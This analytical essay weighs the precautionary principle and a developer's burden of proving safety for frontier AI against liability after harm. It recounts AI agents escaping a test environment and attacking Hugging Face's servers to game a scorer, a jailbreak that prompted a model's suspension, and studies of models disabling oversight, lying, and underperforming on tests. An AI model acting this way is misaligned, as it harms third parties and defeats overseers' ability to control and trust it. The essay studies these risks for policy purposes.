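# The precautionary principle for advanced AI and the developer's burden of proving safety

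## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for activities that might cause serious harm. All of them hold that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify delaying protection. The stronger ones also require an activity's proponent, the person or firm that wants to carry it out, to show that it is safe before it can proceed. German lawmakers used an early form against air pollution and dying forests in the 1970s, and environmental treaties later spread the principle. Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators discounted the chance of lung disease for lack of proof, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

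For advanced AI, a strong version of the precautionary principle would require a company to show that a system is safe enough before training, using or releasing it. The company would carry the burden of proof, meaning that it would have to supply the evidence and could not proceed if the evidence was inconclusive. Without such a rule, the burden usually falls on governments, which have to show that something is dangerous before they can restrict it.

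The argument is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers run structured tests, called evaluations, to learn what such a model can do and how it behaves. Some people who want proof of safety beforehand are concerned about a possible future system, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Their gravest concern is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

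### Three formulations

Governments adopted the most widely cited version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a government facing a threat of environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone protection. The rule applies only when the threat is "serious or irreversible" and the measures are "cost-effective", and states apply it "according to their capabilities". A government therefore does not violate Principle 15 if it does nothing because the damage would be slight or the remedy would cost more than it is worth. Principle 15 also places no duty on private firms.

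Six years later, a private meeting produced a far more demanding text. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an organisation that links science with the public interest, convened 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what harmed them. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even where science has not fully established cause and effect. They said the party proposing the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". They also wanted an open and democratic process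 that includes the people affected and considers every alternative, including not going ahead. Unlike the Rio Declaration, their text does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

Officials in Brussels tried to turn the principle into administrative guidance. In the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the executive body of the European Union set out when it would invoke precaution and what it could then do. Officials begin with a scientific evaluation, as complete as the data allow. They may turn to the principle once that evaluation has identified potentially dangerous effects and gives "reasonable grounds for concern", but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure they take then has to meet six conditions. It must

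- be proportional to the level of protection that the EU has chosen;
- treat comparable situations alike;
- be consistent with similar measures already in force;
- rest on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- remain open to review as new data arrive;
- be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

A ban can satisfy these conditions, and so can a research project or a recommendation. The Commission wrote that in some cases the right answer may be not to act. Laws that require approval before sale already treat a product as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show that it is safe. For other products, a specific measure might put the burden of proof on the producer, but the Commission wrote that "this cannot be made a general rule".

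### Weak and strong versions

Lawyers usually call the Rio formulation weak and the Wingspread formulation strong. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) writes that weak versions permit a government to regulate under scientific uncertainty, while strong versions make some regulation the default response to a serious threat and require the proponent to overcome that default by proving that the risk is acceptable. Sachs, a law professor who defends the strong version, declines to use the Wingspread wording because it lacks the word "serious"; without such a threshold, he argues, officials would have to take costly measures against trivial dangers. The default "hold" he proposes could be a restriction on use or a warning label instead of a prohibition.

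The strong version is older than the Rio conference. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces it to the World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities "should not proceed" while their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". He accepts the weak version but considers it a truism. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects the strong version as self-defeating because inaction also creates risks.

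The versions can be compared using a general form that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the economist Alan Randall: if the evidence for a threat exceeds a level E and its seriousness exceeds a level T, the response should exceed a level R. The Rio text set T at serious or irreversible damage and limited R with a cost test. The Wingspread statement lowered T to any harm at all. The Commission tied R to a chosen level of protection and asked for a scientific evaluation before anyone claimed that the evidence had reached E.

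Neither Randall's formula nor, on the usual reading, the precautionary principle itself settles who has to produce the evidence. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that most experts do not think the principle calls for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof. Someone who wants AI developers to carry the burden therefore has to write that into the rule, because citing the principle is not enough.

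### What a burden of proof leaves open

Even a text that assigns the burden can leave most of the rule unwritten, because people use the phrase for several different things.

The burden of proof can mean the job of supplying evidence or the risk of losing when the evidence is inconclusive. Common-law lawyers call the first the burden of production and the second the burden of persuasion, and a statute can assign them to different parties. It could oblige a developer to run evaluations and hand over the results, yet still require the regulator to prove danger from those results, in which case the regulator would lose every unclear case. In the press release that accompanied its communication, the European Commission (2000) conflated the two, writing of measures that assign "responsibility – or the burden of proof" for producing scientific evidence. A company can accept the burden of production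 quite cheaply, but the burden of persuasion may keep its product off the market.

The two sides can also share the burden of proof. Under a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who want regulation would present at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the activity's proponent would supply certain information to win approval. For AI, this would mean that a regulator could demand proof of safety only for systems about which it can state a credible worry, not for every spreadsheet tool.

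A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversed burden requires the proponent to prove safety to a certain threshold, just as an opponent would otherwise have to prove harm to a certain threshold. Critics of precaution often assume that the proponent must instead prove safety with absolute certainty, and conclude that no new technology could ever pass. The encyclopedia calls this a common misconception, but some advocates have invited it. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) requires the proponent to prove the "harmlessness" of the activity. Sachs puts the burden on the same party but would let a legislature choose a milder test, such as "no substantial risk" or benefits that outweigh the risks. It is an open question whether a developer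 could prove that a general-purpose model's risk is acceptable, but no developer could prove such a model harmless, since its users will find uses that nobody listed in advance.

Courts have faced the same difficulty. *The precautionary principle and the burden and standard of proof*, a study of European and Dutch environmental cases, treats the burden and the standard as separate problems. For the burden, it finds that it matters whether a party invokes the principle as an obligation or as a justification. A campaign group that sues a regulator for doing nothing claims that precaution obliged the regulator to act, while a regulator that defends a ban against a manufacturer claims only that precaution justified the ban. An AI statute would probably produce both kinds of lawsuit.

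Finally, a rule has to settle what happens while the question of safety stays open, and there are options between allowing and forbidding. In a thought experiment in *The PP and innovation*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a modern regulator has to rule on the first steam engine. The regulator could refuse it because of global warming, and forgo industrialisation, but could also authorise it and review its effects at intervals, or run small pilots first. Similarly, a frontier model could be released to a few vetted organisations, or used only inside the company under monitoring while testing continues. Holding a model back in this way does not amount to a finding that it is dangerous. Toxicologists often divide the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100 before they apply it to people, and they treat the result as a cautious assumption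 to use until better data replace it, not as a measured property of the substance.

Set against these questions, the formulations leave many blanks, above all in the column for the standard of proof.

| Formulation | Who supplies the evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | Standard of proof | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1992 | Open | Open, though uncertainty alone cannot defeat protection | Open | No delay of cost-effective protection on grounds of uncertainty |
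| SEHN, 1998 | Proponent | Proponent | Open | Precautionary measures of any kind |
| European Commission, 2000 | Officials begin; a measure may pass the task to the producer | Often users or authorities; the producer under approval laws or a specific measure | Open | Reviewable measures, from a recommendation to a ban |
| Sierra Club, 2001 | Proponent | Proponent | Harmlessness | No delay of protection on grounds of uncertainty, with no cost test |
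| Sachs, 2011 | Proponent | Proponent | Acceptable risk, as the legislature defines it | Restriction by default, from a warning to a ban |

### One inconclusive test under two defaults

A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter. A developer wants to release a frontier model that might be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack from start to finish without expert help. Everyone agrees that the model is too dangerous for open release if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. The developer tests it twenty times in a sealed environment, and it succeeds once.

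One success in twenty attempts neither shows the danger nor rules it out. If the true success rate were 10%, twenty attempts would yield one success or none about 39% of the time. If it were only 1%, they would yield at least one success about 18% of the time.

Under a conventional scientific standard of proof, a party proves its claim only if a result at least as favourable to it would occur no more than 5% of the time when the true rate is exactly at the 10% line. To prove that the model is over the line, the regulator would have needed at least five successes out of twenty, and there was only one. The developer also fails to prove that the model is under the line, because a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would produce one success or none 39% of the time. The same model, judged by the same test and standard, is therefore released if the regulator carries the burden of proof and withheld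 if the developer does.

The standard of proof can also change the outcome. If the rule tolerated an error rate of 40% instead of 5%, the developer would win with the single success it already has, without any change in who bears the burden of proof.

For most results this test could produce, the default decides whether the model is released. Even twenty failures in a row would not clear the model, because a model with a 10% success rate fails twenty times running about 12% of the time. To clear it, the developer would need 29 attempts without a success, or 46 with at most one, with the number fixed in advance. This arithmetic also assumes that the testers drew out everything the model can do, which no real evaluation can take for granted. The developer has a strong reason to run the extra attempts under the hold default, but none under the release default, where more testing can only endanger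 a release that it already has.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arcuri argues that a presumption of safety may lead firms to deliberately avoid gathering information. Sachs found this pattern in American chemicals law as it stood in 2011, before Congress amended it. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, the law required no routine risk assessment, and basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. I think the analogy with AI is imperfect, since AI developers do test their models for their own reasons, but a default of allowing release gives them little reason to keep testing until doubts about safety are resolved.

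### False clearance and false alarm

Whoever decides an unclear case can make two kinds of error. A false clearance allows an unsafe system, and a false alarm blocks or delays a safe one. Statisticians call such errors type I and type II, but which is which depends on the starting presumption. A false alarm is a type I error if the system is presumed safe and a type II error if it is presumed dangerous.

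Research scientists usually try hardest to avoid asserting a connection that does not exist, because a false assertion distorts the body of knowledge for a long time, while a missed connection only slows them down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that regulators are in a different position, since falsely believing that a substance is safe might be disastrous. Several philosophers therefore interpret the precautionary principle as a preference, in regulation, for false alarms over false assurances of safety.

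That preference has a price, and a little arithmetic shows its size. Take a hundred models with the same inconclusive result, of which ten are in fact dangerous. Releasing them all produces ten false clearances and no false alarms. Holding them all produces no false clearances and ninety false alarms. More generally, if p is the chance that such a model is dangerous, C the cost of a false clearance and A the cost of a false alarm, holding is the better policy when

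p × C > (1 − p) × A

If ten models in a hundred are dangerous, precaution is justified only if a false clearance is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet for a model that might contribute to a catastrophe, but it is not for one that might help students cheat.

People invoke precaution precisely when nobody can credibly estimate p. The cost A is also hard to estimate, because it can include harm to the public as well as lost revenue. Vecchione (2011), reviewing the statistics behind the burden of proof, warned that rules designed to avoid one type of error may make other errors more likely and so endanger people. For example, a model that was put on hold might have found flaws in hospital software before a criminal did.

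Moving the burden of proof reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. In the invented case, a larger test of two hundred attempts would clear nearly every model with a true success rate of 1%, and fewer than one in twenty of those at 10%. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that the precautionary principle helps much with AI, because the principle adds no certainty to the weighing of risks and benefits. That is a fair description of the principle, but a burden of proof is meant for decisions that people have to make without certainty. It can add knowledge only indirectly, by giving someone a reason to run the larger test. A developer could then present the results in, for instance, the structured argument that engineers call a safety case.

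### Medicines and chemicals

Producers in some industries have carried this burden for decades. Sachs gives the American review of new drugs as an example of strong precaution. The manufacturer has to make the case for a drug, which the Food and Drug Administration examines before it goes on sale, and the cost of this process may also affect which companies can compete.

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, divides the burden of proof between companies and authorities. Manufacturers and importers must register a substance, with safety data, before they make or import a tonne or more of it a year. For certain listed substances of very high concern, they also need an authorisation, which the applicant must justify. To restrict a chemical under the separate restriction procedure, the authorities must demonstrate the risk.

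## Choosing between proof beforehand and response after harm

Few products go through anything like drug review. Companies usually sell first, and courts and officials step in when something goes wrong. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the normal order of Western technology policy, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the exceptions. Legislators have mostly followed it with internet companies since the 1990s, making them liable for illegal material once they know about it, not for failing to foresee it. Requiring AI developers to prove safety beforehand would depart from this order, so its supporters have to explain why control after the fact (ex post control) would not be enough.

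Ex post control takes several forms. Victims can sue for damages, and regulators can order a recall. Governments can use emergency powers once a threat becomes clear, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Investigators can reconstruct an accident so that other firms avoid repeating it.

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a firm that expects to pay has a reason to take care. American negligence law requires reasonable care, and following industry custom does not always excuse a firm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. The paper concludes that voluntary AI standards may already carry legal force, since a court could use them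 to decide what reasonable care requires.

The strength of this deterrent depends on what the firm expects to pay:

expected payment = p × s × min(H, W)

Here p is the chance of harm, s is the chance that victims identify the firm, sue it and win, H is the size of the harm, and W is the most the firm can pay. The firm faces the full cost of its risks only if s is 1 and W is at least as large as H.

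Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. On average, the precaution would save the public $10 billion. A firm worth $100 billion, with an even chance of having to pay damages, would save only $0.5 billion on average, so it would rationally refuse to take the precaution. If the firm were certain to have to pay damages, it would just break even.

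### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when on safety rules before it, and found that the answer turns on four things:

- whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it;
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause;
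- whether it might escape suit;
- what each system costs to run.

Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative costs generally favour liability, while injurers' inability to pay for the harm they cause and their chance of escaping suit favour regulation. He expected neither system to do well alone and recommended combining them for many hazards.

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, because they hold the training records and the results of internal tests. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' safety practices as often highly opaque to outsiders. On Shavell's reasoning, this gap in knowledge counts against detailed safety rules. For example, the European Commission's draft of the EU's AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether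 a dataset is free of errors without a good idea of the truth it should represent, and that even a perfect dataset becomes outdated as the world changes. Legislators softened the final text, which requires freedom from errors only "to the best extent possible".

Officials can place the burden of proof on a developer without knowing how to make a model safe, because they can leave the method to the developer and require it to produce the evidence. The gap between what developers and officials know therefore weakens the case for detailed rules but strengthens the case for giving developers the burden of production. It does not settle who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, because officials who know less than the developer may misread its evidence. Even the developer may not know enough, since it cannot account for a danger it has never looked for.

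The second test, ability to pay, favours regulation for the worst risks. A large developer could compensate the victims of a data leak or a failed product, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, and under bankruptcy law victims can collect no more than the company owns. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which speeds up compensation but does not limit the damage itself. They suggest that a similar cap could reward AI developers who adopt rigorous safety practices. But a cap also lowers W in the formula, which weakens the deterrent unless the certifying body checks those practices well.

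In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil defends liability by proposing punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Courts would then charge a developer, while it could still pay, for the uninsurable risk it took. This would improve deterrence considerably, provided that small accidents come first and courts can estimate how close those accidents came to disaster.

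A developer may also avoid being sued, because harm from a general-purpose model often passes through a user and victims may not know that a model was involved. Nuclear law addresses a version of the first problem by keeping operators liable for harm that third parties cause when the operator's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI misuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their case. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it foresaw no agreement.

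The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does not require victims to prove fault, and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But only natural persons can claim under it, so a company would have to claim under another law if an AI agent broke into its servers.

Shavell argues that liability has lower administrative costs because courts spend money only on accidents that happen, while a licensing office must review every applicant. This is a strong objection to reviewing every AI product, but a weaker one to reviewing frontier models, because few companies can afford to train them. The AI Act already uses training computation to single out general-purpose models, presuming that those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations have high-impact capabilities. Delaying useful models is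 probably a greater drawback of prior review than its administrative cost.

### The case for waiting

Shavell's tests take the risk as given, but the best argument for waiting is that nobody understands the risk well until people use the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society could change it cheaply but does not know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. His example was an early British commission on the motor car that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

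Both supporters and opponents of precaution can use Collingridge's dilemma. Opponents point to the dust from early cars, since a strict rule from that period would have targeted the wrong harm. Supporters point to everything that became hard to change once cities depended on cars. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct later, which is an argument against both a permanent ban and an irreversible release.

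In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that society should deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He therefore also sets a burden of proof, but places it on the critic. His main worry about placing it on the developer is that a society that plans for every hypothetical disaster will forgo benefits no one could have predicted.

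Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied similar reasoning to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. They contrast the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so government should remove obstacles to them and add safeguards where necessary. They argue that restricting AI over speculative harms slows its adoption and reduces a country's growth and competitiveness.

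Castro and McLaughlin's premise is plausible for most AI products, including nearly all those on sale when they wrote. But the dispute over frontier models is about whether some of them are exceptions, and a claim about most innovations cannot settle that.

Kretschmer and colleagues make a case for waiting that relies less on optimism. They argue that regulators cannot write a rule to prevent every possible harm, because a model has too many uses. They would rely mainly on liability, divided between developers and the firms that deploy AI according to where the harm comes from. Firms would then need to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain a system after a breach of the law.

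The proposal suits errors that recur and that a company can trace and fix. It suits a single very large accident less well, because retraining the model afterwards does not repair the damage. People can learn from harm only if it is visible, can be traced to its source and leaves them able to respond. A limited release can also provide experience while exposing people to less risk. Sometimes the people who bear the risk are not the ones who chose to experiment, as happened in July 2026.

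### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that can take many steps on their own, such as running code. These agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. According to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who studied the incident at OpenAI's request, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

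OpenAI had earlier warnings. The following dates come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
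| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
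| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports |

OpenAI did not yet know it had caused the attack when the victim disclosed it. The company discovered its agents' part in the attack a week after the peak ended, and published a full account five weeks after that.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. They also reached an account at another service and a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider. The damage to the public seems to have been small. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, according to The Record, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

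Authorities had few obvious ways to respond. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. Prosecutors convicted the worm's author by showing that he meant to enter computers without permission, even if he did not mean to damage them. OpenAI says its agents' behaviour was unintended, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to find a person who intended the break-in.

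The investigation did produce the kind of learning that advocates of waiting expect. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 agent transcripts, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. Other developers can use the findings from both. But METR and Redwood had access because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The June warning fell outside that period and became public through OpenAI's own report.

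It is less clear that a burden of proof would have prevented the attack. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered it, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. The agents also escaped during a safety evaluation. A duty to prove safety would lead to more such evaluations, which could make escapes more likely unless developers also had to show that their test environments were secure. If that had been required, what OpenAI's staff saw in May would have counted against continuing.

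### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A month before the attack, the US government had shown how quickly it could stop a model. Anthropic, a rival developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model in a letter to the company. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

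Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, which lets officials tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, though the order covered all foreign nationals. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

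The larger doubt is whether answering a user's question counts as an export. The user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and export officials have treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised this objection. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them.

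The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The concern was a jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers, meaning a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government published no assessment to check it against. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

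The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also refuses harmless requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Public access returned on 1 July.

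A supporter of ex post control would see the episode as proof that a government can act within days, before any known harm, and reverse itself within weeks. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping the possible export first and judging the technical merits later. In practice, though, Anthropic carried a burden of proof from 12 June onwards, with no stated standard for meeting it. The company argued that treating every narrow jailbreak this way would essentially halt new frontier releases. But it supports giving government the power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process.

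Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standing review process, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure. The order of events fits his diagnosis. The White House chose a voluntary framework for pre-release review on 2 June, and the Commerce Department acted outside it ten days later. A government without a prior rule may therefore improvise one under pressure rather than let developers innovate without permission. A sceptic could reply that officials who misuse an emergency power might also misuse a licensing power. That risk depends on who judges the evidence and what limits Congress sets on any new shutdown power.

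### What could be undone

Commerce restored access to Fable 5 after 18 days. Customers lost work and Anthropic lost sales, but if the order was a false alarm, its direct effects were mostly temporary. At Hugging Face, engineers could replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers, though nobody can make copied code secret again. For harms of this size, responding afterward has advantages, and errors toward either too much or too little restriction were survivable.

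Fable 5 was easy to withdraw because it ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no recall will reach every copy. The July attack lasted for days without OpenAI's knowledge, so the power to shut the agents down would have been useless until someone noticed them.

Neither event provides much evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing in the published findings shows that they sought wider destruction. But the attack shows that containment and monitoring can fail together at a leading developer, and a more harmful system would have to get past those same defences. Recovery from a limited intrusion is not evidence that people could recover from a catastrophe, because lawsuits, recalls and investigations depend on institutions that survive the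 harm.

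## Judging whether AGI and existential risk justify precaution

People who want proof of safety before anyone builds AGI usually argue from four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could cause irreversible harm, up to human extinction.
2. The probability of that harm is uncertain, but too high to ignore.
3. Trial and error cannot correct the mistake, because nobody would survive extinction to learn from it.
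4. Clear evidence of the danger may come too late for anyone to act on it.

Extinction rules out trial and error by definition. The other premises are claims about AI, and sceptics dispute all of them. Even if they are all true, they show only that waiting for harm is a bad plan. Whether to delay a particular system also depends on what people would lose from the delay and how much it would reduce the risk.

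### How people could lose control

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes how a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. Developers train a system with a reward signal that only approximates what they want, so the system may learn to pursue something else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

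That failure was harmless because the agent could do nothing else. A system with a wrong goal and far greater abilities could gather money and influence, exploit security flaws and copy itself across servers until people could no longer stop it. People might also give up control voluntarily, since companies and armies that keep expensive human checks may lose to rivals that drop them.

In the international report, Bengio and colleagues write that to cause a loss of control, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They found early signs of the ability in laboratories, where models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But Bengio and colleagues judged that 2025 systems could not cause a loss of control,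 partly because agents failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress.

Their evidence ended in December 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days. This progress weakens one reason for thinking that a loss of control is remote, but it does not show that AI systems tend to seek power.

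Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects objections to taking such scenarios seriously. Some sceptics think AGI is centuries away. Others think that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, or that a system would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programmed one in. Yampolskiy opposes the sceptics and compares some of them to climate change deniers, so his catalogue is more useful for seeing the range of objections than for judging them fairly.

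Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of conditions and fail if any one of them is not met. This is a good reason to distrust a vivid story, but the combined probability is not always negligible. If each of the three conditions in the international report had a 20% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. At 50% each, it would be 12.5%. Even if one sequence fails, catastrophe could still happen in another way, such as through deliberate misuse.

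### What the experts' numbers can support

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, which they reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

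For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and had them argue for months. The median specialist in AI risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

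Some prominent people give higher figures. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, a broader outcome than extinction.

These probabilities are based on judgement, because there is no record of past AGI projects from which to calculate them. A change of wording doubled the median in the largest survey, and both studies predate the models of 2026. Still, the studies show that well-informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more, and that many of them do not regard the danger as fanciful.

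*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that alarm among leading experts about AGI is enough to meet the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage, and that international law obliges states to act. The argument follows that of the small island states, which invoked precaution in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when the scientific consensus was weaker than it is now. The comparison supports acting before consensus, but climate scientists could already measure rising carbon dioxide and explain how it traps heat. There is no comparable measurement for AGI, so expert alarm makes the danger plausible but is little guide to its size.

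In the international report, Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in useless or harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a policy, but they explain that more testing may not resolve the dilemma quickly, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the test failed.

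Evidence can also arrive gradually. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning that did limited damage, and gradual progress towards AGI might produce many more. Yampolskiy compares gradual progress to the climate warming by a few degrees in a century, and a sudden jump in AI capability to it warming by 100 degrees in a week. The claim that evidence will come too late is much stronger for a sudden jump than for gradual progress, and nobody knows which to expect.

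### Comparing delay with its cost

Expected value is the usual way to compare options when someone is willing to estimate probabilities. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a government is considering whether to delay a model for testing. Let p be the chance that the model causes a catastrophe if nobody tests it, d the share of such catastrophes that testing would avert, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the delay. Delay pays when

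p × d × L > C, or p > C / (d × L)

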